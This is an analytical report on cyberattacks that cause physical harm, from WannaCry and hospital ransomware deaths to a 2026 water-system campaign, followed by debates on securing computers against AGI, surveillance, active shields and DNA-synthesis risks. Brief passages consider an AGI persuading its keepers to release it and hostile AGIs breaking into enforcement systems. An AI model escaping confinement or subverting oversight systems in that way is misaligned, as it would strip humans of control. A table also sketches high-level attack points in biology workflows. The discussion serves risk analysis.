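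This attack came closer than any other in this period to deliberately killing people. With the safety computers disabled, the intruders could have separately created dangerous conditions, and the plant would not have shut itself down. A physical key on the controllers could have blocked the new program, but staff had left it in the position that allowed changes. The same make of controller protects thousands of other plants, but the intruders would have had to learn how each plant worked before they could do much harm there.

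### WannaCry and NotPetya

WannaCry and NotPetya, the two attacks that spread furthest in 2017, hit ordinary Windows computers. Both used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and an unknown group had published in April. Microsoft had already released a fix, but many organisations had not installed it. This is a much clearer case than Stuxnet of an elite developer's tool passing to others, although Western governments blamed both attacks on states, WannaCry on North Korea and NotPetya on Russia.

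In May 2017, WannaCry encrypted files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded a ransom. A researcher stopped its spread within hours by registering a web address he had found in its code, which happened to act as an off switch. In Britain, it disrupted more than 80 National Health Service (NHS) hospitals, where staff diverted ambulances and cancelled operations, according to *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. Most of the hospitals were working normally again in about a week. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports almost 20,000 cancelled appointments and a cost of £92 million.

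NotPetya started in June as a false update to an accounting program that most Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but its makers designed it to destroy data, and victims could not recover their files by paying. It also stole passwords, which let it take over computers even when their owners had installed Microsoft's fix. It spread through the networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine, stopping work at ports run by the Danish shipping company Maersk and interrupting vaccine production at the American drug company Merck. The US government put the total damage at about $10 billion.

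After the NotPetya attack, Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, partly through luck. The malware had destroyed every copy of the records used to identify users on the company's network, except for one in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office.

### Deaths during attacks on hospitals

Ransomware can cut hospitals off from test results, scans and medical records. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) studied attacks on American hospitals from 2016 to 2021 to find out whether patients die as a result. They used records from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65.

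The researchers looked at people who were already in hospital when the attack began. Comparing everyone treated before and during an attack would be misleading, because hospitals under attack send many patients elsewhere. Patients still in hospital are usually sicker than those who have gone home, so the researchers measured the same difference at hospitals that were not under attack and subtracted it.

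The in-hospital death rate rose by 1.27 percentage points, from a base of about 3.7%. When the researchers used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison, the rise was 1.40 points. These estimates amount to about one extra death for every 70 to 80 patients already admitted. The 95% range for the lower estimate is about 0.4 to 2.1 points, calculated from the standard errors in Neprash and colleagues' appendix. Leaving out the two largest attacks reduces the lower estimate to 1.15 points, and its range then just includes zero.

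In a 2023 draft covering 74 attacks on 163 hospitals, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay found a smaller rise of 0.77 points with one comparison group and 1.2 with the other. They found larger effects in the 31 attacks where the press had reported diverted ambulances or delayed care, as one would expect if the attacks were the cause. But they found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days. Some patients may have died slightly earlier than they otherwise would have, or in hospital instead of at home, or the data may have been too noisy to show the rise. The attacks probably did increase deaths, but it is uncertain by how much. In 2023 the researchers estimated that the attacks had killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over the six years.

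Hospitals near one under attack have to take extra patients. The review *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* cites a study of people whose hearts had stopped outside hospital and were taken to these neighbouring hospitals. The share who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%, but the lower figure is one patient in 22, too small a sample to give a reliable rate. Neprash and colleagues found no detectable rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals across all the attacks they studied.

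The evidence on whether WannaCry harmed patients is mixed. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found about 6% fewer admissions a day at infected hospitals but no difference in deaths in emergency departments, though they called deaths a crude measure of harm. *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, a study of a different question, found higher mortality in 2017 at hospitals that WannaCry had affected. A few days of disruption seem unlikely to explain a difference in a whole year's figures. Hospitals with outdated computers may have been short of money for other things too, which could have raised mortality.

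Individual deaths are hard to attribute to cyberattacks. An American mother sued a hospital over her baby's death, which she linked to a ransomware attack. The hospital denied responsibility, and the two sides settled (SecureWorld, 2024). In 2025 King's College Hospital in London said that a long wait for a blood test, caused by an attack on its laboratory provider the year before, was one of several factors in a patient's death.

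### A trillion-dollar blackout

*Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurer Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, estimated what a much larger attack might cost. In its scenario, an unidentified group hires programmers who spend months getting a malicious program into more than 100 power-station control rooms in the north-eastern United States. Protective relays prevent damage at 57% of them. The attackers disable safety systems at some of the others and, one day in July, damage 50 generators in quick succession. The grid becomes unstable, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power.

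About half the area has power again within three days. Some places go without it for much longer, partly because companies keep undamaged generators switched off until they know what happened to the others. The scenario has three versions.

| Generators damaged | Time to restore 90% of the region | Loss to the US economy over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 weeks | $243 billion |
| 50 | 3 weeks | $544 billion |
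| 100 | 4 weeks | $1,024 billion |

The attackers do the same damage in the first two versions, but slower recovery more than doubles the cost. The trillion-dollar figure depends heavily on economic modelling, since businesses' direct loss of sales in that version is $223 billion, less than a quarter of the total.

Even in the worst version, 90% of the region has power again in four weeks, whereas Peterson and colleagues warned of months or years. Repairing the generators and cleaning the computers takes a year, but most people have electricity in the meantime.

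Lloyd's called the scenario improbable and said it was not a prediction, but treated it as within the range of once-in-200-years events that insurers must be able to survive. Nothing close to it has happened. In the mildest version, people go without power for an average of 3.8 days, or about 350 million person-days in total. That is about 2,000 times the total for the 2015 attack in Ukraine, which was about 170,000 person-days if the attack cut off 225,000 households of three people for six hours.

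Guterl described a worse attack, in which a Stuxnet-like program wrecked a few hundred American generators. He wrote that replacing them could take many months, because the world makes only a few hundred a year. Food, fuel and medicine would run out, he predicted, and people would die in the thousands and "eventually the millions". He gave no model for the deaths, and his attackers would have to destroy several times as many generators as those in the Lloyd's scenario. The shortage of replacements is the more solid part of his argument, since it would slow the recovery however the generators were destroyed.

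### Food without industry

David Denkenberger, an American engineer, has studied what would happen if electricity failed across a continent or the whole world and stayed off. In a 2021 paper, he and colleagues including Anders Sandberg listed coordinated cyberattacks among the possible causes, along with solar storms and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere.

Without electricity, factories that make fertiliser and pesticides would stop, as would the refineries that make fuel for tractors and lorries, and electric pumps would no longer water the fields. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Jessica Moersdorf, Denkenberger and colleagues estimated that yields of the world's main crops would fall by 15 to 37% in the first year, while farmers could still ration stored fertiliser, pesticide and fuel, and by 35 to 48% in later years, once those stocks had run out.

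A fall of that size would not necessarily starve the same share of people, because roughly a third of the world's grain goes to animals and people could eat much of it instead. But somebody would have to transport it without normal fuel supplies or telephones, so Denkenberger recommends planning in advance and setting up backup radio communications.

The yield estimates assume that industry has already stopped worldwide, so they are little help in judging how likely an intrusion is to cause such a failure. An intruder would have to break equipment on many separate grids faster than crews could fix it, and keep factories in unaffected countries from sending replacements. The intruder would also have to understand those grids, whereas a solar storm could hit many at once regardless of how they work.

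### Why physical attacks are hard to scale

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued from the attack on Natanz that an attacker needs much more than a good exploit. The attackers had to know how that particular plant worked and keep its operators from noticing. That favours rich states, and even they delayed Iran's enrichment only modestly. Lennart Maschmeyer, who studied the attacks on Ukraine, argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that attackers have to trade off speed, strength and control. A fast attack is likely to be weak, and a strong one either escapes the attacker's control or takes long preparation, which gives defenders more time to find it.

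These are good reasons to doubt that a simultaneous attack could wreck hundreds of different plants, but weaker reasons to doubt that an attack could cause crude disruption. The attackers behind NotPetya did not need to know how a port or a vaccine factory works, because both depended on Windows. Industrial equipment is also less varied than it looks, since many plants buy their controllers from the same few companies. Studying each plant may also be taking less work, as Sabin (2026) suggests in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*.

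### Physical damage from 2018 to 2026

Most later attacks interrupted a service without destroying much equipment.

| Year and place | What happened | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, United States | Colonial Pipeline shut its fuel pipeline after ransomware hit its office computers | About six days |
| 2022, Iran | Intruders released a video of molten steel spilling and burning at a steelworks; the company said it had prevented serious damage | Unclear |
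| 2024, Lviv, Ukraine | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating in freezing weather | Almost two days |
| 2025, Norway | Intruders opened a valve at a dam, with no reported harm | About four hours |
| 2025, Poland | About 30 wind and solar sites lost contact with the grid operator, and attackers ruined some controllers | No blackout |

Cases of serious damage to heavy equipment are still rare. Besides Stuxnet, the best known is from 2014, when Germany's information security office reported massive damage to a furnace at an unnamed steelworks.

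A much broader attack came in July 2026, when intruders reached internet-connected controllers at American water plants, changed the administrators' passwords and disrupted operations. Municipal Sewer & Water (2026) reported more than 30 targets in Minnesota and nine in Michigan, and said the attackers had gone after equipment from one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation. The US cybersecurity agency later said that more than 100 systems had been targeted, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Target Over 100 U.S. Water Systems in a Single Month* (2026). By December, the attackers were known to have compromised hundreds of American water facilities and hit thousands of industrial devices in more than two dozen countries, according to McLaughlin's *Hacks on water facilities more widespread than previously thought, new research finds* (2026).

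The harm at each plant was usually small. The FBI's July notice, *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), lists flooding and loss of pressure, which can let untreated ground water seep into pipes. Some utilities told people to boil their water (Lyngaas, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*, 2026). Utilities may issue such notices as a precaution, and state officials said the attacks had not compromised the quality of drinking water.

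In the same month, suspected Iranian hackers knocked a small British power plant offline for four days. The outage had no noticeable effect on the national supply, according to *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026). American agencies had been warning since April about Iranian-affiliated attacks on industrial controllers.

The sceptics therefore underestimated the attackers' reach. The attackers got into equipment at hundreds of sites, partly because it was similar and exposed to the internet. The sceptics have so far been more accurate about damage, because the attackers who reached controllers did not poison a city or put a pumping station out of action for months. It is less clear how much of this was because the task is difficult and how much was because the attackers did not try.

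### Defences that do not need perfect software

Operators can limit the damage even if an intruder gets in. The methods below work because a broken pump or generator stays where it is, whereas a self-copying product would spread.

**Isolation** means keeping control computers off the internet, and ideally off the office network. If managers need to see readings, the operator can install a one-way link, whose hardware lets data out but nothing in. But then nobody can fix or adjust the plant remotely, which is expensive for a small utility with few staff. Isolation also has to cover everything people carry in. Natanz was not connected to the internet, but Stuxnet could still spread on memory sticks.

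**Manual operation** restored power in Ukraine and kept some American waterworks running in 2026. The FBI's notice lists the ability to switch to manual operation among the factors that determined how badly each plant was affected. Staff need working hand controls and enough practice to use them, and a plant that has cut its workforce may have neither. Some processes are also too fast or complicated to run by hand.

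Mechanical limits work regardless of the computer's commands. A relief valve opens when the pressure is high enough to overcome the force of a spring. If a waterworks feeds a chemical from a small tank that a worker refills each morning, an intruder can release at most one day's supply. But software now enforces many limits that were once mechanical, including those in modern protective relays. Mechanical limits also make a plant less flexible, because someone has to alter the hardware when the process changes.

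Spare parts matter most for equipment that takes a long time to make. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and delivery can take more than a year. Keeping spares ties up money in machines that may never run. If many sites use the same design, they can share spares, which is cheaper and makes repairs faster, but identical equipment is also more likely to have a shared flaw, which makes the grid easier to attack.

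**Rehearsing recovery** makes repairs faster. In the Lloyd's scenario, restoring power to 90% of the region in two weeks instead of three saves about $300 billion. Grid operators can practise restarting from a complete blackout, when power stations have no outside electricity to help them start. In 2018 the US defence research agency DARPA held such an exercise on Plum Island, off New York, where engineers worked to restore a small grid while a team of attackers tried to stop them. Companies can practise by regularly rebuilding a computer system from backups kept offline. Maersk had many copies of its network records, but all except the one in Ghana were online.

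## 2017–2022: The argument that computer security must come first

In a 2017 paper, Christine Peterson, Mark Miller and Allison Duettmann called trustworthy computers a prerequisite for safety from nanotechnology and AI. Peterson had co-founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, Duettmann was also at Foresight, and Miller was a computer scientist at Google who worked on security. Hand-operated valves and spare pumps can limit the damage at a waterworks, but they would do nothing against a product that copies itself or an AI system that keeps looking for another way in. The three argued that a defence against either would have to run on computers.

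### Three premises

Their argument has three premises.

1. Biological attacks are a subset of nanotechnological ones. Living cells are full of molecular machines, and advanced nanotechnology could build those as well as kinds that never evolved. A world safe from every nanotechnological attack would therefore already be safe from biological attack.
2. Cyberattacks are a subset of what artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do. AGIs would often be able to find vulnerabilities and invent exploits, so a world safe from them would already be safe from ordinary intruders.
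3. Every system that enforces rules runs on computers. Peterson and colleagues expected the knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly, so it would not be enough to seal the first one in a box. Other systems would have to hold the rest to agreed rules, and an AGI that broke into those systems could ignore the rules. A network that looked for nanotechnological weapons would have the same weakness.

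In some cases, but not all, the premises show that people can't be safe without secure computers. They never show that having secure computers is enough to make people safe.

The claim about biology is true almost by definition, but what it implies depends on how the world becomes safe. Sensors that detect any dangerous particle in the air, whoever made it, would also cover viruses. A lock on every nanofactory might prevent every nanotechnological attack, but somebody with ordinary laboratory equipment could still grow a virus. Safety from biology does not bring safety from nanotechnology either, since a vaccine is no help against a swarm of insect-sized armed drones.

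The claim about AGI has a similar gap. People would need secure computers to be safe from hostile AGIs loose on the internet, but they would also be safe if nobody had built an AGI, or if existing AGIs had no wish to attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and others hoped to prevent such a wish by giving the first AGI a good goal. Peterson and colleagues thought this was a mistake, because it made humanity's safety depend on first answering moral questions that people have disagreed about for thousands of years.

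An AGI confined to perfectly secure computers could still talk to people, and Bostrom had warned that it might persuade its keepers to let it out. Peterson and colleagues couldn't rule this out, but such gullibility seemed implausible to them, and they suggested experiments to measure it. This is one of the weaker replies in the paper, since ordinary criminals regularly talk employees into giving them passwords.

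The claim about enforcement is nearly right. A relief valve enforces a limit without a computer, and so would the artificial "vitamin" in the Foresight guidelines. But somebody building a weapon would leave out such safeguards, and finding that person takes sensors and something to interpret the readings. Any automated search for hidden weapons therefore needs computer security, but security isn't sufficient, because a secure computer will still carry out a bad rule or act on false readings if somebody tampers with its sensors. Secure computers also protect all their owners, including people who design weapons, and the police could no longer get those people's files by hacking.

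So anyone who plans to rely on automated enforcement should secure the computers that run it before turning them on. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's. It doesn't imply that computer security should be funded before vaccines or stored food, which help people whether or not their computers are secure.

### Why nothing worse had happened

Peterson thought the danger from insecure computers was already serious. She told Robert Wiblin in *Christine Peterson on the ’80s futurist movement* (2017) that automated attacks could leave people without food, water or electricity. She called this a huge catastrophic risk, though not an existential one.

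*Gaming the Future* (2022), by Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, gives two reasons why computer attacks had not destroyed civilisation. The first is that attacks needed the attention of skilled people. Wrecking many different systems takes many different vulnerabilities, and somebody had to find each one and write the exploit. The second is that those most able to destroy civilisation did not want to. Rich states, above all the United States, could pay for all the skilled people they needed, but mostly used them for spying.

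The actual events in one of the book's examples fit this better than the book's description of them. In 2020 intruders hid a malicious program in an update to network software made by the American company SolarWinds. The book gives the number of affected companies as 30,000, but that is roughly how many customers used the product. Up to 18,000 of them installed the update. The White House later counted about 100 companies and nine federal agencies that the intruders then broke into. The intruders had a way into thousands of networks, but exploiting each one took people, so they chose the most valuable. They also stole information and left the machines working.

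The explanation leaves out that civilisation survived computer intrusions partly because people could repair the damage. NotPetya's makers did want to destroy data, and their program spread by itself, but Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days.

### What the Cyber Grand Challenge showed

The paper argued that the shortage of skilled attackers no longer protected anyone. It cited a DARPA contest in which a winning system found unknown vulnerabilities and exploited them without human help. The paper dates the contest to 2018, but DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* dates the final to 4 August 2016 and says the competition began with more than 100 teams.

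Seven machines competed in the final. DARPA (2016) had planted bugs in software that nobody had analysed before and loaded it onto a special network. Each machine had to find the bugs, fix them in its own copies of the software within seconds and exploit them in its opponents' copies. Mayhem, a system from a Pittsburgh team, won the $2 million first prize.

The organisers of DEF CON, a hacking conference held in Las Vegas the same week, then let Mayhem compete against some of the best human teams in the world, and it came last. Mike Walker, who ran the contest for DARPA, had said that any other finish would be "shocking".

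The contest showed that a machine could find a flaw and exploit it on its own, but only in software written for the occasion, with deliberately planted flaws. This fell far short of attacking thousands of real systems at once, and the 2022 claim that this threshold had been passed was too strong. By 2026 AI models could find flaws in ordinary software, so the claim is now much closer to the truth. The 2017 paper had also forecast attack software that would look for new flaws while in contact with its target.

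DARPA held the contest to help defenders, who were short of skilled people too. It cited estimates that a flaw lasted ten months on average before someone found and fixed it. Automation can shorten that time as well as the time an attacker needs, but the faster repairs help only the owners who install them.

### "Small kills all"

If attackers no longer need much skilled labour, people's safety depends more on what attackers want. *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of the Foresight Institute's *Gaming the Future*, uses the phrase "small kills all" for the prospect of ever fewer people being able to cause ever greater destruction. The chapter suggests that, with more than seven billion people alive, it might be only a matter of time before somebody who wants to destroy civilisation gets the means.

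In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. Real ones need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In his scenario, anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have collected all the glass, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because other scientists would have rediscovered it. Bostrom thinks many cities would have been destroyed even if things had gone fairly well.

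His hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing crimes and working together. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people (about 1.2 billion in 2026), or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

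Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is at least 8,000 people. Nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation with a technology that does not exist yet, so he assumes the number is as likely to be between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100, or between 100 and 1,000, and so on. On that assumption, persuading half of the 8,000 not to attack would lower the risk by only about 8%, because the risk is proportional to the base-10 logarithm of the number of willing attackers, which would fall only from 3.9 to 3.6.

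The economist Robin Hanson doubted that individuals were becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about an early version of Bostrom's paper, he wrote that he had yet to see data showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He quoted Anders Sandberg, who had found that AK-47 rifles have about as much killing power per dollar as nuclear bombs, which also need large teams. Hanson also quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held that one person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. Kelly's claim seems too strong, but two cases give it some support. A co-pilot who deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015 killed 149 other people, and a sailor who set fire to a warship's gunpowder in 1800 could have killed several hundred.

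Hanson's point counts against claims that the trend is already visible, but it is less relevant to inventions still to come. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a planet with magnesium sand and a carbon dioxide atmosphere. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, and their records would show no trend towards larger ones. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, so once they understood enough chemistry, any one of them might be able to set the whole surface alight. Nielsen had checked the chemistry only roughly, but the example still shows why a reassuring record is weak evidence about undiscovered technology.

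### Watching everyone

Bostrom's general remedy is to give governments the power to stop almost any individual from carrying out a forbidden act, and to stop one another from using such technologies in war. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what the policing might involve. Everybody wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs interpret the pictures and sound and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Bostrom estimates that if a tag cost $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

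Such a system would take years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning. A laboratory could publish a result one week, and a blogger could explain the next week how to kill people with it. So Bostrom considers building the system early and leaving it mostly unused. He admits that this would make oppression more likely, and that a world government could become a single point of failure. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the costs. In the discussion of *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay critical of Bostrom, one participant complained that the essay treated a possibility Bostrom had analysed as a recommendation. Another argued that mass surveillance wasn't necessary against a biological danger, since very good vaccines or protective equipment would be enough.

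Even small error rates are a problem at this scale. Suppose the system watches eight billion people, including 8,000 who are each planning to destroy a city. Using invented error rates, suppose it identifies 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. The police then have the names of 7,920 plotters and about eight million innocent people, roughly a thousand for each plotter. Bostrom guessed that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each plotter. The 80 plotters the system missed are still free and could destroy 80 cities.

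Bostrom notes that the authorities running the Panopticon would not need to break anyone's encryption, because they could watch people type. Anyone who broke into the system could do the same, and would see the passwords to banks, power stations and laboratories, which could open the way to thousands more intrusions. Leaving the system on standby would not prevent this, because the cameras and microphones would already be in place.

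*Defend Against Physical Threats* gives other reasons to distrust a central power. Its officials are individuals too, and some may be malicious. The more power an office has, the harder ambitious people will compete for it, and outsiders can threaten the families of honest officials. The paper also uses Hanson's argument that if one of several great powers ruins itself, others can take its place, but a world government that ruins itself ruins civilisation too. A popular government doesn't guarantee restraint either. In a 1945 poll, almost a quarter of Americans agreed that their country should have quickly dropped many more atomic bombs before Japan could surrender.

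Supporters of world government can answer that the worst destruction so far has come from wars between independent states, which a world government might end. The sociologist James Hughes argued in IEET's *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* that futurists notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm from having no government. He thought the worst of Stalin's rule affected the average Russian less than lawlessness affected the average Somali. The comparison is poor, because famine and terror under Stalin killed millions, but he was right that a lack of government also kills people, though less visibly.

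### Schneier's narrower remedy

Schneier asks for much less in his book *Click Here to Kill Everybody* (2018). He admits that the title exaggerates. According to *Takeaways from Bruce Schneier's New Book* on Schneier on Security, he defends it by arguing that attackers can already crash cars and disable power plants, and that doing either at scale could kill very large numbers of people.

He proposes that governments regulate the companies that make connected products, even though this would slow innovation. Schneier on Security's *For Safety’s Sake, We Must Slow Innovation in Internet-Connected Things* (2018) gives an estimate of over 11 billion such devices that year, not counting phones and computers, almost twice as many as two years earlier. Regulating their makers is far less intrusive than watching eight billion people. It would also reduce the number of machines an intruder can reach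 and limit what each machine can do. But it would take years to have much effect, because people keep cars and boilers for a long time, and it would not stop somebody from making a weapon in a private laboratory.

The police Bostrom describes would need to see everything, whereas Schneier wants governments to put defence ahead of their own spying. Schneier on Security's *Click Here to Kill Everybody by Bruce Schneier* (2018) describes his criticism of agencies that weaken everyone's security so that they can break into computers themselves.

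Peterson told Wiblin about a harsher proposal, from someone she did not name, in which the National Security Agency (NSA) would announce that in ten years it would publish every vulnerability it held. Everyone would have until then to move to secure systems. Wiblin asked whether Microsoft and Apple wouldn't just patch the flaws. Peterson answered that patching such systems was like mending a pail that keeps rusting through somewhere else. Many owners would probably miss the deadline, though, and intruders could then use the NSA's whole collection against them. Earlier that year, WannaCry and NotPetya had spread even though Microsoft had already fixed the flaw they used.

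### Active shields

Peterson and colleagues wanted protection against small groups without a central power. They started from the active shield that Drexler had proposed in 1986 to stop dangerous replicators. Joy found the idea frightening, and so did the novelist John Robert Marlow, who called it "seemingly suicidal" in a 2004 essay on Nanotechnology Now. Marlow conceded that his own alternative, a "superswarm", was insane in its own way.

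In the 2017 version, the machines would also watch one another. Several countries or groups would each run part of the shield. If one part began attacking people or stopped following the rules, the other parts would disable it by force. Everyone could inspect the design, and all the parties would switch on their parts at the same moment.

Peterson and colleagues thought people could design and simulate such a shield well before anyone could build it, leaving time to agree on the rules. But they didn't expect anyone to use that time well, because finished designs would create a Hobbesian trap, with each side tempted to strike first.

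### Three kinds of monitoring

A shield works only if its operators know what to stop. A nuclear weapons programme is hard to hide, as Joy had pointed out, but a biological or nanotechnological weapon might come from a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment. Peterson and colleagues point to the illegal drug trade, which operates in secret on an enormous scale despite decades of policing. They add that weapon makers could use the same secret channels for money, and that legalising drugs might shrink those channels.

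They compare three kinds of monitoring.

- Surveillance from above: the state watches everyone. They expect it to lead to abuse, and an intruder who reached the central store could read all of it.
- Mutual transparency: everyone can watch everyone, including the police. The writer David Brin proposed this in *The Transparent Society* (1998). It could hold abuses in check but would end privacy. An intruder would have little left to steal, although false records might still do great harm.
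- Automatic tripwires: machines collect the information in encrypted form, and people see it only if it meets a test that everyone agreed beforehand.

They prefer tripwires, which *Defend Against Physical Threats* compares to a bomb-sniffing dog that reacts to explosives and reveals nothing else about what is in a bag. Some of the necessary mathematics exists. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, and a zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it.

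William Binney, a senior official at the National Security Agency, developed a partial model of this technique called ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to link them to a serious crime. The agency cancelled it shortly before the attacks of September 2001 and later adopted a system without those protections. ThinThread shows that the technique was at least worth trying, but also that an agency able to build such protections into a system can leave them out, and may prefer to.

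Tripwires would also make some intrusions harder to notice. If an intruder changed the test to ignore one laboratory, a human watcher would not spot the gap, because no human sees the raw data. Leaks would be hard to detect too. If one part of a shield fires a weapon, the other parts can detect it, but they probably can't detect it secretly passing on somebody's medical records.

### If an intruder takes over the shield

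An intruder could blind the shield so that it didn't respond to a real attack, or set off a false alarm so that it attacked innocent people. An intruder who controlled a single part could forge evidence against another part, causing the rest to destroy it. Controlling most of the parts would give the intruder command of the shield's weapons.

Having the parts watch each other helps only to the extent that their flaws differ. Suppose, again with invented figures, that nine equally strong countries each run one part, and any five can overpower the other four. Suppose also that each software design has a 1% chance each year of containing a flaw that lets an intruder take over every part that uses it.

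| Software used by the nine parts | Chance each year that an intruder controls five or more |
|---|---|
| Nine separate designs | About 1 in 80 million |
| Three designs, each used by three countries | About 1 in 3,400 |
| One design used by all | 1 in 100 |

Nine independent designs would cost far more than one, and all nine would still follow the same agreed rules, so a mistake in the rules would affect every design. The calculation also assumes that the countries are equally strong. If one has more force than the other eight together, an intruder needs only that country's part, and the chance is 1 in 100 again. *Gaming the Future* acknowledges that the world is not balanced in the way its shield requires. The United States dominates militarily, China is rising, and both would have to give up a good deal of power.

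The closest existing system is probably a blockchain, a shared record that many computers check and no single owner can alter. In 2016 a thief took about $60 million from an investment fund called the DAO by using a flaw in the fund's program, which ran on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum itself worked as designed. Most of its users then agreed to adopt a new version of the record in which the theft had not happened. Peterson and colleagues called this a terrible precedent because it showed that a majority could override the rules. The larger difficulty for a shield is that its users could not reverse deaths the way Ethereum's users reversed the theft.

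Peterson and colleagues recommend a similar balance for AGI, with many systems serving different people and none able to dominate. Their model is the US Constitution, whose framers divided power because they did not expect to find perfect rulers. They argue that if people can control the first AGI well enough to choose its goal, they can also stop it from taking over, and they can share the technology with others. But a company that can control its own system might not want to share it. Copies of one model would also all have the same flaws, even the copies meant to keep the others in check.

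The shield is also less decentralised than it sounds. Peterson and colleagues write that it would maintain "an effective monopoly of force", a common definition of a state. It would have to act in countries that had never agreed to it, because one unwatched laboratory might be enough for a disaster. The parties running it would divide power among themselves, but everyone else would live under rules they could not refuse. In their 2022 book, Peterson and colleagues admit to a "great fear" that an active shield would be a permanent military takeover. They want to try anyway, because they expect states to build automated surveillance and weapons whether or not anyone designs limits for them.

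One of their proposals, which needs no shield, would put a recorder in every machine able to kill people, including today's drones, and make the footage of each death public after a delay. They would accept a delay of 20 years at first and try to negotiate a shorter one. The recorder would also need protection from intruders, since anyone who could alter the footage could hide who had given the order.

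## 2017–2026: Biology that is designed and made by computer

Biologists already send computer files to companies and machines that turn them into physical DNA, although nobody has built a nanofactory or an active shield. In 2002 chemists built a working virus from its published sequence. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first private efforts to prevent misuse to that experiment. Peterson and colleagues counted biological attack as a branch of nanotechnological attack, and it is the branch for which the tools exist.

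In *Cyberbiosecurity: From Naive Trust to Risk Awareness*, published online in 2017, Jean Peccoud and colleagues argued that biologists trusted their computers and suppliers too readily. "Cyberbiosecurity" now means protecting biological work from computer intrusions.

### From a file to an organism

DNA carries instructions as a long string of four chemical letters. Centre for Future Generations' *Emerging biotech atlas part two* explains that in DNA synthesis, scientists use chemicals or enzymes to build a string from scratch instead of copying an existing one. They write the sequence with design software, then order the DNA and receive it by post. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* compares this to buying any other laboratory supply. Some laboratories have their own machine for making DNA, called a benchtop synthesiser.

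A careful supplier screens each order before making the DNA, checking who the customer is and comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. When the DNA arrives, laboratory staff have to put it into cells, grow them and test whether the result works.

| Stage | What an intruder could do | What might still stop the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Steal unpublished designs or alter a file | Screening, or comparison with a clean copy |
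| Order | Alter an order, or use a trusted customer's account | Screening, or a call to the customer |
| Screening | Steal or alter the list of dangerous sequences, or switch off the check | A separate second check, or laboratory staff |
| Synthesis | Make the machine produce something nobody approved | Reading the DNA's sequence before using it |
| Laboratory work | Alter instructions or results, or disable alarms and air-pressure controls | Trained staff, sealed cabinets, protective clothing |
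| After a release | Delay or falsify test results | Doctors who notice odd cases, isolation, treatment |

Intruders with their own laboratory and training would mainly want to steal a design or get past the supplier's checks. Those with neither would have to trick a real laboratory into doing the work, and its staff would have many chances to notice that the DNA did not match the design or that the cells were behaving strangely.

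### What researchers have demonstrated

The best-known demonstration went in the opposite direction, from DNA to a computer. In 2017 Peter Ney and colleagues at the University of Washington encoded a malicious program in a strand of synthetic DNA. When they sequenced the strand and processed the resulting file, the program gave them control of the computer. But they had added the vulnerability to the processing software themselves and turned off standard protections, and even then the attack worked only about 37% of the time. Their survey of ordinary DNA-analysis software was more worrying, because it found that insecure programming was common and an intruder could exploit it without using DNA.

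In 2020 Rami Puzis and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel published a letter in Nature Biotechnology describing how malicious software on a biologist's computer could change a DNA order without the biologist noticing. An order in an honest customer's name might therefore not be what the customer wrote. The researchers also disguised 50 test sequences and checked them with the method in the US government's guidance of the time, which missed 16. They chose those sequences to test the method, so the result is not a failure rate for real orders. The experiment produced nothing harmful.

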